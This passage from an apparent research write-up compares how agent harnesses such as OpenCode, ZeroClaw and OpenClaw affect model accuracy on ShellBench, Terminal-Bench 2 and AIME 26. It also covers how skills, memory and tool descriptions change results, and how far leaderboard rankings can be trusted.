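| OpenCode | 73.2% | 10 | 24 |
| ZeroClaw | 77.8% | 13 | 18 |

At least one of the four settings solved each of 175 questions, while the model alone solved 159. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent would benefit from this only if it could choose the right setting for each question. The figure of 175 also reflects four attempts per question, so a fairer comparison would give the model alone four attempts.

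Harnesses made a much bigger difference on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 35 in the reference harness, 26 in OpenClaw and 13 each in ZeroClaw and OpenCode. The best and worst results differed by 25 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points between harness averages on ShellBench. The Terminal-Bench figures come from a single, smaller model and older harness versions, and crashes counted as failures. The small effect on ShellBench may therefore not apply to other models or less polished harnesses.

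In the tests of single parts, removing the tool descriptions mostly lowered accuracy in ZeroClaw but mostly raised it in OpenCode. Kimi-K2.6's gain in OpenCode on the AIME 26 maths problems came entirely from greater consistency, since it solved 29 of the 30 problems on all four attempts.

Zhou and colleagues then added "skills", which are files of written guidance that an agent can open. One library covered mathematics and the other covered general work such as documents and web design. Average accuracy rose in only 2 of 16 comparisons. In ZeroClaw, Kimi's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell even though it opened the maths guide on every attempt. But half of the comparisons used the general library, and there is little reason to expect web design advice to help with maths or science, so these results are weak evidence about skills written for a specific task.

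On AIME 26, Qwen could keep notes from earlier attempts at the same problem, from earlier problems in the set, or from the previous year's competition. All three kinds of memory improved its score in OpenCode but lowered it in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. OpenCode put earlier solutions in the prompt, while the other two searched for summaries, so the form of the memory may matter more than whether Qwen has any. Even with memory, Qwen scored lower in every harness than the 89.2% it scored without one.

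### Realism and control

ShellBench is the most realistic of these tests, but it has no condition without tools, so its results can't separate failures to find the right files from failures to use them well. AlphaDiana includes a condition without tools and can test one part of a harness at a time. But its tasks are exam questions and coding problems, and most of the exam questions need no files, whereas the dinner task is impossible without access to the folder.

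Researchers could combine the two approaches with little extra work. For the dinner task, they could put the few relevant files directly into the prompt and ask the model to choose. The difference between this score and the agent's would estimate how much having to search 180 files lowers performance. They could also run one harness with and without a single instruction, such as a reminder to list every source, and count how many of the 331 failures disappeared.

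Until someone does this, large gaps between models are safer to rely on than exact rankings. In all five harnesses, ShellBench's top three models each beat all eight models ranked fifth or lower. The order among those three varied by harness, with Astra first in Pi and Codex, Fable in Hermes and Claude Code, and Sol in OpenClaw. Muse Wonder Full, fifth on average, came fourth in Pi and tenth in Claude Code. A company that picks a model from a leaderboard and runs it in a different harness may see a similar change in rank, so it should test that model and harness together on its own files.
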